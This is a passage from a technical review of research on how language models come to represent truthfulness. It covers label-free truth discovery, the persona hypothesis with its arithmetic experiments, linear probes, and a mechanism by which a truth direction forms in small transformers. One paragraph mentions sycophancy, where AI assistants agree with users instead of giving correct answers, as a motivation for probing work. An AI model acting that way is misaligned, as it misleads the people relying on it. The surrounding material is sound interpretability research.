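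To see why, imagine a second generator. In its world, Ada lives in town 5, and everyone else also lives one town further along than in the first world. The second group of speakers is now truthful, and the first group lies by moving everybody one town back. The two generators produce every possible text with exactly the same probability. A method without labels can use only the text, or a model trained on it, so it must behave the same way in both worlds. If it picks the truthful group in one world, it picks the lying group in the other, so it is right half the time across the two, however large the corpus or the model.

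The symmetry can also arise by accident. To show that truth discovery can overrule a majority, Li, Gao and colleagues give an example in which three sources name the birthplaces of six politicians. Sources 2 and 3 agree on Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt. Source 1 agrees with Source 2 on Washington and with Source 3 on Obama, whom both place in Kenya. All three differ on Gandhi. The survey reports that truth discovery correctly picks Source 2's answer for all six, including Hawaii for Obama. But swapping Sources 2 and 3, and also Washington and Obama, leaves the pattern of agreement unchanged. The pattern alone therefore gives no basis for trusting Source 2 over Source 3, so the correct result must depend on something else.

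Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, study how to pay people for honest reports that nobody can check. They consider people who agree to swap the names of their observations, for example by all reporting "good" when they mean "bad", but are otherwise honest. They show that a payment scheme designed without advance knowledge of how common each observation is cannot always pay honest people strictly more than people who swap. They regard such swaps as unnatural and risky because they need extreme coordination. Strangers filling in surveys are unlikely to coordinate this way, but in an artificial corpus one line of the program coordinates all the liars perfectly, and on the web propaganda and popular misconceptions can coordinate people who have never met.

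### What breaks the symmetry

A learner can identify the truthful group if something in the corpus or outside it distinguishes truth from falsehood. The most common assumption in the literature is that truthful sources are in the majority. Parisi and colleagues choose between their two solutions by assuming that most sources beat chance, and *Embroid* (2023) assumes that every source does. In the town world, adding a fourth truthful speaker would let a learner identify the truthful group, provided it assumes that the larger group is right. That assumption can be badly wrong on difficult questions. Li, Gao and colleagues cite a task of extracting facts from documents in which 62% of the true answers came from only one or two of the 18 systems. They also note that most truth-discovery methods start by giving every source the same weight, so their results may depend on the majority being right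 even when this assumption is unstated.

When errors are scattered, agreement can identify the truthful speakers even if they are a minority. Under random falsehood in the town world, two truthful speakers give the same answer about 81% of the time. Two untruthful speakers, or one of each, agree only 10% of the time, the rate for random choices among ten towns. The truthful speakers are therefore the only ones who agree with one another more often than chance. But this method also favours any group with a shared misconception. Li, Gao and colleagues found that the most frequent height for Mount Everest in Google's top search results was 29,035 feet, although they considered Wikipedia's figure of 29,029 correct.

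The truth may also take less information to describe than the lies. If the liars gave every person an arbitrary but fixed wrong town and an equally arbitrary wrong river, a learner would need to store 100 facts to reproduce their claims. It would need only 60 to reproduce the truth: the towns of 50 people and the rivers of ten towns. But lies that contradict the generator's map can also be as simple as the truth. If the liars move every town up by one and every river up by two, they put everyone who supposedly lives in town 5 on river 6. A learner would find this map as orderly as the real one if its text covered only people, and not which river flows past which town. A preference for simplicity can even favour the liars. If they put all 50 people in town 5, their version of who lives where takes one fact instead of 50.

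A learner can check who is truthful by using text that depends on the facts and not on any speaker's honesty. Suppose the town world's generator also printed delivery records showing the town where a postman found each person. Only the truthful group's statements would predict these records. The questions and answers in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' corpus serve a similar purpose, because they fit the definitions under only one of the two tags. This check works only if the learner has reason to trust the records more than the speakers. If liars write delivery records too, the records are just more statements of unknown reliability.

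Finally, someone can tell the learner a few of the answers. In the fully symmetric town world, one correct label is enough. If Ada lives in town 4, the first group is truthful, and the learner can read off the other 99 facts. In the three-source example, the value of a label depends on how the sources answered the question. If all three say "yes" and the label confirms it, accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 become 84 times as likely as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If only the best source gave the correct answer, the label is almost useless, because the two solutions make that outcome about equally likely (0.054 and 0.056). A wrong label on a question where all three agree is equally strong evidence for the wrong solution. Even a correct label can mislead the learner if reliability varies by topic. In the version of the town world where three speakers are truthful about towns and lie about rivers, a learner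 that trusts them because of a label about Ada's town will get every river wrong.

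## Truthful and untruthful groups of speakers

A label about Ada's town helps with the rivers only if speakers who are reliable about towns are also reliable about rivers. Joshi and colleagues propose that language models come to treat true statements differently from false ones by learning regularities of this kind from web text. They call this the persona hypothesis.

### The persona hypothesis

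Joshi and colleagues start from Andreas's account, in which each speaker writes according to a set of propositions they believe. They define a persona as a hidden variable that emerges during training and clusters speakers by what they have in common. If a speaker has never mentioned some proposition, the model can guess their view from the views of other speakers with the same persona.

The hypothesis is that models can cluster speakers by features their texts share, and that some speakers in web text are more truthful than others and have enough in common for a model to cluster them together. Joshi and colleagues give the example of Wikipedia and the journal *Science*, which both use formal language and cite many sources. A model that groups the two can predict that Wikipedia will be accurate on a topic that only *Science* covered in the model's training text.

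The claim about models is not specific to truth. A model could group conspiracy theorists in the same way, since they also share a vocabulary and a set of beliefs. An artificial corpus can test only this claim, because whoever writes the generator decides whether its speakers form groups, while the other claim depends on who writes on the web. Joshi and colleagues therefore also ran tests on Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions, but their controlled evidence comes from arithmetic.

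### The signed equations

In the arithmetic corpus, the generator picks a speaker, an operator and two numbers at random, then uses the true or false reading of the operator, depending on the speaker's reliability. If the readings are x + y + 17 and x + y + 52, the equation for 37 and 58 ends in 112 or 147.

The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, with four layers and 128 activations per token at each layer. Each digit is a separate token. Joshi and colleagues trained it for 20,000 steps, with 512 equations per step. For a corpus with eight operators, this is about 46 passes over the 224,000 training equations.

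### Predicting whether an answer will be true

In their first experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained models on corpora with four speakers and 8, 12, 16 or 20 operators. In the version with a truthful group, speakers A and B are truthful on every operator, and C and D are truthful on none. In the version without one, each speaker is truthful on a different quarter of the operators. Any two speakers interpret exactly half of the operators the same way, so all pairs are equally similar.

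Joshi and colleagues next trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the equals sign, before the model had produced any digit of the answer, to predict whether the answer would follow the true reading. They used half of the operators for training and the other half for testing, so memorising which speaker is truthful on which operator would not help. They repeated this with three random divisions of the operators. The probes scored higher on the corpora with a truthful group at all four sizes. Without the group, the scores varied widely from one division to the next.

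Joshi and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis, but there is a simpler explanation. The model needs the speaker's identity to predict the answer, so its activations at the equals sign should encode it. When A and B are always truthful, a probe that detects only the speaker can learn from the labels to classify A and B as truthful and C and D as untruthful. That rule works equally well on the other operators, so the probe would succeed even if the model stored the four speakers as unrelated names.

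In the corpus without a group, detecting the speaker doesn't help and can even mislead. Each speaker is truthful on two of the eight operators, and half of the operators are used for training. A given speaker has about a one in five chance that both of his truthful operators fall in the training half, in which case he is truthful half the time in training and never in the test. If neither does, the reverse is true. A speaker's record on one half is therefore a poor guide to the other, which may explain some of the variation.

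Splitting the probe's training and test data by speaker instead of by operator would test for grouping more directly. A researcher could train the probe on equations by A and C and test it on equations by B and D. If the model represents A and B as similar, the probe should classify B's answers as truthful without having been trained on any of them.

Joshi and colleagues report the score from the model's best layer, which they chose using the test operators themselves. This inflates the scores somewhat, probably more for the corpora without a group, where scores vary more, so it is unlikely to have created the difference between corpora with and without a group.

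A bigger problem is that Joshi and colleagues use the F1 score, which depends on how common truthful answers are. It combines how many of the answers a probe marks as truthful are truthful with how many of the truthful answers it finds. If the model always gives a speaker's usual reading, half of its answers are truthful in the corpus with a group and a quarter are in the corpus without one. A probe that called every answer truthful would then score 0.67 with a group and 0.40 without one. The weighted version they used for Alpaca averages the scores for truthful and untruthful answers. On that version, a probe that always gave the more common answer would score only 0.33 with a group and 0.64 without one. The town world avoids the problem because half of its statements are correct with or without a group.

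### Extending a speaker's habits to a new operator

The second experiment tests the model's predictions instead of using a probe, and it is better evidence of grouping. The corpus has seven speakers and four operators. A and B are truthful on all four operators, and C is untruthful on all four. D, E, F and G use only the first three operators in the training text. D is untruthful on all three, G is truthful on all three, and E and F are in between. After training, Joshi and colleagues gave the model equations in which one of these four speakers uses the fourth operator, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the true and false answers.

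This setup matches the example of Wikipedia and *Science*. The model has seen A, B and C use the fourth operator, but has seen G use only other operators. To predict G's answer, it has to use the fact that G's readings match those of A and B wherever their topics overlap.

The true reading of the fourth operator gives the first two digits of x + x. The false reading adds the last digit of x + y to the first two digits of y. For x = 37 and y = 58, the true answer is 74 and the false one is 63. Knowing the first three operators does not help with the fourth, so the model can learn both readings only from A, B and C.

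The model predicted the true reading for G and the false reading for D. Both results varied little between the four runs, while those for E and F varied more. D's result is more informative than G's, because a model that ignored the speaker and followed the fourth operator's usual reading would favour the true answer for everyone. About 63% of the training equations with that operator use the true reading, because two of the three speakers who use it are truthful. The prediction for D shows that the model combined what it had learned about him with what C does.

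Joshi and colleagues compared this with a corpus in which A, B and C are truthful on sets of operators that overlap little or not at all. With that corpus, the probability of the true answer for D to G was close to 0 in some runs and close to 1 in others. No learner could have done well here, since the speakers had no shared pattern for it to extend. The conclusion that models generalise truthfulness only when there is a truthful group therefore partly reflects the corpus. The experiment's main finding is that a small transformer uses such a pattern when the text contains one, although nobody trained it to do so.

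The model put nearly all its probability on one answer, and which answer it favored varied between runs. An ideal learner with no evidence either way would have split its probability between the two. The training loss never covered these combinations of speaker and operator, so it did not penalize the model for overconfidence on them. A model's confident answer about an unfamiliar combination is therefore weak evidence that it has learned a general rule.

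The evidence for grouping also comes from very few speakers. C is the only untruthful speaker whom the model sees using the fourth operator, so the model could base its prediction for D on D's similarity to C, without a general category of untruthful speakers. The corpus does not support a simple rule that a speaker who is truthful on one operator is truthful on all of them, because E and F are exceptions. A version with dozens of speakers in each group, some of whom never use a given operator, would show whether the model forms categories or only matches each speaker to the most similar one.

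### Whether the model computes both answers

Joshi and colleagues also asked how the model arrives at an answer that depends on the speaker. It might first identify the speaker's group and then compute one answer, or it might compute both answers and then choose. In preliminary experiments, they used the model trained on the corpus with a truthful group. They trained one linear probe on its last layer to predict the true answer and another to predict the false one, regardless of which the speaker would give.

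Because answers can have several digits, each probe predicted only the first digit on which the two answers differ. If the true answer is 23 and the false one 26, one probe uses the activations at the "2" to predict the 3, and the other uses them to predict the 6. Control probes had to predict the answer that a different, randomly chosen operator would have given. If the activations contained only the two operands and the probes did the arithmetic, the control probes should have done well too. The figures below are the probes' accuracies on unseen equations with the fourth operator.

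| What the probe predicts | D (untruthful) | E | F | G (truthful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 92.7% | 91.9% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Control for the true answer | 47.8% | 45.4% | 45.3% | 46.3% |
| False answer | 96.4% | 94.7% | 90.8% | 79.3% |
| Control for the false answer | 24.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 23.9% |

Both answers were much easier to predict than the controls, whoever was speaking. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model computes and stores all possible answers and then picks one according to the speaker's persona. They add that this could help explain why further training on truthful answers works so well on large models. Such training would only have to change which answer the model picks.

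However, the generator gives the model another reason to keep both answers, because no speaker is completely reliable. If a truthful speaker uses the false reading 10% of the time, the model has to compute the false answer to give it the matching probability of 10%. A model that computed only the true answer, gave its digit 90% and spread the remaining 10% evenly over the other nine digits would have an average penalty of 0.54 on the digit where the answers differ. A model that put the whole 10% on the false answer's digit would have a penalty of 0.33. Training therefore rewards the model for computing the false answer even when the speaker is truthful.

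The choice of layer supports this explanation. After the last layer, the model only has to convert its activations into probabilities for the next token. If it had picked one answer and dropped the other, the rejected answer should have been hard to find there. But the false answer was still readable 79% of the time for G, and more often for the less truthful speakers. The model seems more likely to be weighting both answers by how likely the speaker is to give each. Joshi and colleagues could test this by adding speakers who never err, since keeping the false answer for them would not improve the model's predictions.

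The controls are also imperfect. The control for the true answer scored about 46% and the control for the false answer about 25%, although the model had no use for either answer, so some target digits must be easier to guess than others. If the researchers drew a new operator for every equation, the controls were also at a disadvantage, because the probe could not identify which operator's answer to report even if the model stored the answers for all four. Their description is equally consistent with keeping the operator fixed for each probe. The gap between 25% and 79% is too large to dismiss, but the controls don't establish how much of it reflects computation inside the model.

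The two readings may also differ in difficulty, although Joshi and colleagues tried to match them. The true reading of the fourth operator depends only on x, while the false one depends on both numbers and requires two additions. They chose the operator definitions at random for each of the four runs, which may have evened out this difference if it also changed which reading counted as true.

### What "truthful" means in the arithmetic corpus

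In the first experiment, truth and falsehood are interchangeable. The word "true" is only the researchers' name for one of two randomly drawn constants.

Relabelling the corpus shows how much the results depend on which readings are called true. Suppose a model has been trained on the corpus with a truthful group and eight operators. The model and the text stay the same, but the answer key for operators 5 to 8 changes so that the reading formerly called false becomes the true one. Speakers A and B are now truthful on the first four operators and untruthful on the last four, while C and D are the reverse. No speaker is truthful on everything, so the corpus no longer has a truthful persona by the researchers' definition. A probe trained on operators 1 to 4 and tested on 5 to 8 should now get almost every answer wrong, although it reads the same activations.

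The model has learned which speakers use the same readings. This separates true from false answers only when the groups happen to match the answer key. On the web, such a match would depend on whether sources that are accurate about one subject are usually accurate about others. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that truthful sources do not agree on every fact, whereas the truthful speakers in their experiments share the same reading of most or all operators.

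They also say that their experiments provide evidence only that truthful personas exist. Without knowing which features a model uses to group speakers, or whether those features are spurious, they consider it hard to conclude that a model has robustly learned what truth is. A formal style, for example, would be a poor guide to truth if truthful writers and liars both used it.

The hypothesis is difficult to refute because its definition of a persona is so broad. Joshi and colleagues mention a rival explanation, in which a few statements on the web come with comments on whether they are true, and a model uses these comments to sort the rest. They argue that their definition covers this case too, since the comments would be another feature by which to cluster statements. But if any feature that accompanies truth can define a persona, almost any success at separating true from false statements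 would confirm the hypothesis.

The hypothesis makes one prediction that could fail. Joshi and colleagues expect models not to generalise truthfulness to contexts for which the training text contains no truthful statements. This must hold in the arithmetic corpus, because the true reading of one operator gives no information about the true reading of another. It need not hold where facts constrain one another. In the town world, for example, a truthful speaker might never mention Ada's town but say that she is on river 4. If the text also states which river flows past which town, that is enough to work out her town. A model that did this would be generalising truth to a question nobody had answered truthfully. Joshi and colleagues did not build a corpus in which this could happen.

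### Extensions of the idea

Later papers on the persona hypothesis have mostly extended it to larger models instead of repeating the arithmetic experiments. One gap they address is that ordinary text has no speaker token. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) treats inferring the speaker as identifying a hidden task from examples. The model receives several first-person statements by one persona and has to produce another statement by the same persona. The researchers measure, from the model's activations, how much weight it gives to each known persona and whether this weight shifts towards the right one as the statements accumulate. This is closer to real reading than an equation with a speaker token, but the personas differ in the statements they would make, not in how accurate they are.

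*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds directly on Joshi and colleagues. Its central hypothesis is that behaviours generalise across settings through the model's representation of the persona it is imitating. A probe aimed at that representation might then work in new settings where a probe trained on the full set of activations fails. One of the behaviours that motivate the work is sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to agree with a user instead of giving the correct answer. The arithmetic experiments show that a probe that identifies a persona can generalise very well and still not indicate what is true on subjects where the persona is wrong.

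Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed a more general version called the persona selection model. On this view, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people as it learns to predict text, and later training selects and refines one of them to serve as the assistant. Joshi and colleagues similarly suggested that further training changes which of several stored answers a model gives, but the persona selection model applies to the assistant's whole character.

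Developers could also write the desired persona into the training text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a generator follows written principles to produce short first-person reflections on ordinary documents. The researchers insert each reflection into its document after a special marker, so that one recognisable speaker recurs throughout the corpus. The marker identifies this speaker, as the speaker tokens do in the arithmetic corpus. The reflections express values, though, so the method gives the model a consistent speaker but does not make that speaker more reliable about facts.

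All these approaches assume that a model can recognise a speaker or a type of speaker. Ravfogel and colleagues say their theory differs from persona accounts on this point because it does not require any individual word or token to be associated with truthfulness.

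## How a truth direction forms during training

Ravfogel and colleagues replace the assumption of a recognisable speaker with a weaker one, the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*. They propose that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. The first claim is evidence about what he will claim next, even if his vocabulary doesn't identify him. This restates the persona hypothesis in a form simple enough to calculate with.

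### What a model gains by tracking one hidden bit

Every document in their corpus has four tokens, $x\;y\;x'\;y'$: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". Each document also has one hidden random variable, $T$. With probability $\rho$, $T$ is 1 and both attributes are correct, so $y = g(x)$ and $y' = g(x')$. Otherwise $T$ is 0 and both are drawn at random from the full list $A$ of attributes.

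Suppose a model has memorised all the facts but ignores $T$. When it predicts $y'$, the best it can do is to give the correct attribute probability $\rho + (1-\rho)/|A|$ and each wrong one $(1-\rho)/|A|$. A model that also has the value of $T$ pays no penalty on true documents, and on false ones it pays $\log_2 |A|$ bits, the cost of a random choice from the list. For a long list of attributes, the difference between the two average penalties approaches

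$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho),$$

which is the uncertainty about $T$ itself. The length of the list drops out because neither model can avoid the cost of the random draw.

Tracking $T$ reduces the loss by 1 bit per document at $\rho = 0.5$, but by only about 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$, the main setting of Ravfogel and colleagues. Most of those 0.08 bits come from the rare false documents, where the model gains by becoming less confident after a false statement. With 512 attributes, a model that ignores $T$ gives the attribute that ends a false document a probability of about 1 in 51,200, for a loss of 15.6 bits. A model that tracks $T$ gives it 1 in 512, for a loss of 9 bits. Tracking $T$ therefore saves 6.6 bits on the one document in a hundred that is false, and about 0.014 bits on each of the others.

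This calculation assumes the model is given $T$, whereas a real model has to infer it from the opening statement. The difference hardly matters with 512 attributes, because a wrong opening attribute proves that $T$ is 0, and a correct one leaves only about a 1 in 50,000 chance that the document is false.

### How a mismatch changes the length of a vector

To study how a network could compute $T$, Ravfogel and colleagues use a simplified transformer with one layer. At each position, the model starts with the current token's vector plus a vector marking the position. It then multiplies the vectors of all the tokens so far by a matrix $W$, averages the results and adds the average. It *normalises* the sum, dividing it by its length, and uses the result to compute a score for each possible next token. Training changes only $W$.

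Each token has one coordinate for its role as an input, written $e$, and another for its role as a possible output, written $u$. When the researchers trained this model on 20 subjects with $\rho = 0.8$, $W$ settled into a clear pattern:

$$W e_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad W e_y = \alpha_2\, e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y,$$

where all four coefficients are positive and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject to which attribute $y$ belongs. The token "France" therefore contributes the attribute that the model expects, Paris, and subtracts its own input coordinate. The token "Paris" contributes the reverse: it adds back the input coordinate of France and subtracts Paris as an output.

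With all four coefficients equal to 1, the contributions of "France Paris" cancel completely. After "France Tokyo", they leave four entries: minus France, plus Japan, plus Paris and minus Tokyo. The general result is that a false statement leaves a longer vector than a true one. If $\zeta(x,y)$ is the sum of the two contributions, then for any wrong attribute $y$

$$\|\zeta(x,y)\|^2 - \|\zeta(x,g(x))\|^2 = 2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2 .$$

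A linear probe cannot measure a vector's length directly. Before normalisation, the vector at the attribute token is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. The vectors for "France Paris" and "Japan Tokyo" therefore have the same sum as those for "France Tokyo" and "Japan Paris". If a probe scored both true statements above its threshold, the two false ones would have the same combined score, so at least one of them would also score above it. Ravfogel and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that the model without normalisation has no truth direction at this position.

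They also prove that normalisation creates a truth direction, and a small example shows how. At the attribute token, the vector contains the token's own coordinate and the position marker, each of size 1, as well as half of $\zeta$, because the model averages over two tokens. If the position markers add nothing else, the vector has length √2, or 1.41, after "France Paris" and √3, or 1.73, after "France Tokyo". The position marker has the same size in every document, but after division by the length it is 0.71 in the true case and 0.58 in the false one. A probe that reads only this coordinate, with a threshold of 0.64, separates the two cases perfectly and would do so for any other subject.

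Another theorem covers the prediction of $y'$. After "France Paris Italy", the contributions from the opening statement cancel and Rome has a clear lead. After "France Tokyo Italy", nothing cancels what "France" contributed to the score for Paris, so Paris and Rome have the same score. Normalisation adds to the effect because it enlarges the scores more when the vector is short. With all coefficients at 1, Rome's score is about 13% higher after the true opening, and with all at 3 it is about 73% higher.

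This only roughly approximates the best prediction. After "France Tokyo Italy", an ideal predictor would give all attributes equal probability, but the simplified model still favours Paris and Rome, though less strongly.

The derivation assumes that each attribute belongs to one subject. In the town world, five people share each town, so "town 4" could not point back to Ada alone. The expected and observed towns could still cancel as outputs, which would leave a difference of $2\beta_1\beta_2$ between true and false statements. The mechanism should therefore still work when subjects share attributes, but more weakly.

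### Why training produces the cancellation

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a few training steps are enough to build this pattern when $W$ starts as all zeros. Each step moves $W$ in the direction that most reduces the penalty.

1. The model takes a step to improve its prediction of $y$ from $x$. Each subject appears with its own attribute in every true document, while the random attributes in false documents average out. $W$ now links France to Paris, which is plain memorisation.
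2. The model takes another step on the same prediction. Because normalisation fixes the length of the vector, Paris can take up a larger share of it only if something else shrinks. The "France" token therefore starts to subtract its own coordinate.
3. The model takes a step to improve its prediction of $y'$ at $x'$. By now the average also brings in material from the opening statement, so that in "France Paris Italy" the recalled Paris competes with Rome. The step removes this distraction by making the "Paris" token cancel what "France" contributed.

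The result matches the pattern above, up to errors that shrink in proportion to the number of subjects.

None of these steps requires false documents, which contribute only negligible terms in the proof. In the simplified model, the truth direction is a by-product of the cancellation that removes what remains of the opening statement, because this removal fails when the attribute is wrong. The theorem therefore predicts a truth direction even at $\rho = 1$, where every document in the corpus is true. Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed this in the simplified model, which separated true documents from false ones after training only on true ones.

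The proof uses a simplified version of training, with no position markers and very large steps. The model in the proof also trains on the two predictions one after the other, whereas a real model learns both at once.

### Memorisation first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a model in which everything can change, including the token vectors and the attention weights, which set how much each earlier token counts in the average. It has one layer, one attention head and 256 activations per token. The corpus has 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with $\rho = 0.99$. They trained for 50,000 batches of 128 documents, which took at most half an hour, and repeated this five times from different random starting points. During training, they fitted linear probes to the activations to predict whether a document was true. They trained the probes on equal numbers of true and false documents,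 so the rarity of false documents in the corpus could not distort the scores.

The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that point it gave the correct attribute a probability close to 1 in the second half of every document, whether the first half was true or false. It did not yet use the first half to adjust how much it relied on the memorised facts.

A truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. By then the model had read roughly a million documents, about 9,600 of them false. At about the same time, it began to lower the probability of the correct attribute after a false opening, a change that improves its predictions, according to the hidden-bit calculation. The timing suggests that the model uses the signal, but it doesn't prove that the direction found by the probe causes the change in predictions.

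The trained model resembles the simplified one in several ways. Its attention roughly averages the subject and the attribute of the opening statement. Along the main axis of variation, the vectors for a subject and its correct attribute point in opposite directions, so averaging them cancels much of both. Probes fitted before the normalisation step did no better than guessing, but those fitted after it succeeded.

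Ravfogel and colleagues measured the separation by the probes' AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the second subject, where the model predicts the last token, the average final AUC was 0.91. An ideal reader would score almost 1, because the opening statement nearly always reveals $T$. With 4,096 subjects, the AUC fell to 0.86. Models with only 32 activations per token stayed at chance, whatever the number of subjects.

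Whether a probe finds the truth direction depends on which token position it reads. In the one-layer model, the score at the first attribute was only 0.57, although the text up to that point was enough to judge the opening statement. The signal doesn't help the model there, because the next token is a randomly chosen subject. In four of the five runs with three-layer models, one layer compared the first attribute with its subject at the attribute token, and the next layer copied the result to the second subject. Probing only the end of each statement would have found the truth direction in those models and mostly missed it in the one-layer model.

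### How often the text has to be false

The truth direction formed later in training when $\rho$ was higher. Ravfogel and colleagues tried seven values of $\rho$ from 0.5 to 1, and the table lists four of them with the gain calculated above.

| Share of true documents, ρ | Gain from tracking T (bits per document) | Average number of false documents per batch of 128 | Truth direction in the fully trained model |
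|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 64 | Yes, earlier than at 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 1.3 | Yes, after about 7,500 batches |
| 0.999 | 0.011 | 0.13 | Yes, later than at 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The last row contradicts the simplified model, which formed a truth direction at $\rho = 1$. The simplified model has to average over all the tokens so far, so it can get rid of the opening statement only by cancelling it, whereas the fully trained model can stop attending to it. Ravfogel and colleagues observed this, and calculated that when every document is true, training pushes the attention weights towards the current subject. Once the model no longer attends to the opening statement, the model carries no information about whether that statement was true.

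Ravfogel and colleagues concede that this argument doesn't explain why a truth direction still forms when the attention weights can change and $\rho$ is below 1. A likely reason is the gain from the hidden bit, since the opening statement is worth attending to only if some documents are false. At $\rho = 0.999$, however, the gain is about a hundredth of a bit, and nobody has shown that this outweighs the benefit of ignoring the opening statement. Ravfogel and colleagues prove the order in which the parts of the mechanism appear, but they have no theory of why the truth direction forms 6,500 batches after memorisation.

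These results add a condition to the persona hypothesis. Joshi and colleagues expected that truthfulness would not generalise without truthful text. In the fully trained model of Ravfogel and colleagues, a truth direction also fails to form without *false* text, because checking statements does not help a model that sees only correct ones.

### Small transformers on real facts

The results on the corpus of abstract symbols don't show whether ordinary transformers would do the same with real sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore used CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements published by Meng and colleagues in 2022, and selected its 25 most frequent relations, such as where a person was born or which language they speak. They made a false version of each true statement, then paired statements so that both were true or both were false. In 99% of the pairs, both were true.

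The models were closer to standard transformers, with two attention heads and a feed-forward block in every layer. The researchers varied the number of layers and trained each model on only one relation.

The order of events was the same. The models memorised the facts quickly, then developed a truth direction and became less certain after false statements. For the relation that records where people work, probes on the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly by the end of training. Memorisation speed varied little across relations and model sizes, but the speed at which the probability of the correct attribute fell after a false statement varied much more. In a one-layer model, the probe's score rose early, dipped and then rose again, so a researcher who stopped at the dip would have underestimated the final score.

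Every model learned a single relation, so the experiment can't show whether one direction works for several kinds of fact, which is what made truth directions in large models surprising. Ravfogel and colleagues leave this question to later work. They point out that a model trained on several relations would have to store several facts about the same subject and retrieve the right one before comparing anything. Real facts also constrain one another in ways that pairs of isolated statements can't reproduce, as when A is in B and B is in C, so A must be in C.

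### What "true" means in this corpus

Truth here means the attribute that most often accompanies a subject, so the corpora never separate truth from frequency. Even at $\rho = 0.5$, with 512 attributes, the correct attribute is 513 times as common as any one wrong attribute. A model trained on such text learns to detect when a statement conflicts with what the text usually says about its subject. If most documents repeated the same misconception, the model would presumably place it on the true side of the truth direction and the correct statement on the false side.

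Within that definition, the result is stronger than it may look. This corpus, unlike the arithmetic corpus of Joshi and colleagues, has no speaker tokens, so the model has to infer $T$ by comparing the opening statement with what it has memorized.

The researchers describe their mechanism as one way a truth direction can arise, probably among others, and regard the simplified model as a proof of concept. The evidence supports this claim well, because they derived the mechanism mathematically and then found much the same pattern in networks that could have learned something else. The match is weaker when the token vectors can change, since some of the memorisation then moves into those vectors and the pattern varies more between runs.

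### If the errors were consistent

The false attributes in the corpus are random. False documents could instead always give subject $x$ the same wrong attribute $f(x)$. Ravfogel and colleagues did not set out to test this case, so what follows is an inference from their account.

Training would still favor tracking $T$. A model that ignored $T$ would have to split its probability between two answers, for an average loss of $H_2(\rho)$ bits. Tracking $T$ would reduce this loss to zero, the same gain as for random errors.

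The simplified one-layer model, however, could no longer achieve most of this gain. After a false opening statement, the best prediction is now the other answer, $f(x')$, rather than a flatter spread over all the answers. Normalisation multiplies all the scores at a position by the same factor, so it can change the model's confidence but not which answer comes first. The model would need further layers that use $T$ to choose between two stored answers. Joshi and colleagues found evidence that their four-layer model stores both answers.

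The share of true documents would also matter. If it were 99%, a model would still mostly recall the correct attribute, and a mismatch between the recalled and stated attributes would mark a false statement. At $\rho = 0.5$, each subject would appear equally often with $g(x)$ and $f(x)$, so the text would not favour either. A model could still learn which version a document follows, as Andreas's LSTM learned which type of author was writing. A probe trained with labels would detect that distinction and appear to detect truth.

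Some of the CounterFact experiments may already come close to the 99% case. Ravfogel and colleagues describe making one false statement from each true one, but it is unclear whether they drew a new wrong attribute each time. If they drew only one per statement, each subject's wrong attribute was always the same.

The closest direct comparison of random and consistent errors comes from Krestnikov, who measured what models predict and trained no probes. His main measure, the *summed share*, is the probability of the correct solution divided by the total probability of that solution and every wrong one the generator could write. On his main corpus, a model that only matches frequencies scores 50%. His 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0% against random errors. It showed no preference for the truth against a single consistent false rule, scoring 48.8%, or 49.3% among solutions of equal length.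 When solutions that followed the consistent rule outnumbered correct ones by four to one, models preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

The evidence for the effect with random errors is weaker than the contrast suggests. On the main corpus, none of the three smaller models scored above 50%, partly because small models assign probability to strings that never occurred in training. Consistent errors also produced one exception. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

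These results fit the inference that training doesn't favor the truth when errors are consistent, but they do not test whether a truth direction forms. Each of Krestnikov's documents contains a single worked solution, so a hidden truth bit would not help predict any later statement. A model can also keep track of which version a document follows while giving both versions equal probability overall. Researchers could test the inference by changing the generator of Ravfogel and colleagues so that each subject has one fixed wrong attribute and $\rho$ is 0.5. They could then train a probe on half of the subjects and test it on the rest, to see whether the model represents the two versions in the same way for all subjects.

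## Source labels and style as signs of reliability

In the corpora of Ravfogel and colleagues, a model can judge a document only by comparing its first statement with facts the model has memorised. Real documents often carry marks of their origin, such as a website's name or a recognisable style. A model could use such a mark to predict what a source will write next, as Joshi and colleagues' model did with its speaker tokens. It could also absorb more from new text that carries a reliable source's mark, where absorbing a statement means answering related questions as if it were true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for this second effect, which they call *implicit meta-learning* because the model learns how much to learn from each source without a training procedure designed for that purpose.

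### Two tags and two stages of training

Suppose the two random tags are "qwerty" and "plomzk". In the first stage of training, the model reads "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", which defines xyz as an alias for Cleopatra. In a separate document, it reads the question "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". It also reads "plomzk abc Socrates", but the answers about abc don't fit Socrates and might place abc in the UK. Definitions tagged "qwerty" always fit the answers, while those tagged "plomzk" never do. Because the tags are meaningless strings, the model can learn which one is reliable only by connecting definitions with answers in other documents.

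The second stage contains definitions of new aliases, such as "qwerty bgn Darwin" and "plomzk qwe Curie", but no questions. The researchers then ask about bgn and qwe. Their answer key treats both definitions as correct, so a model that ignored the tags would do equally well on both.

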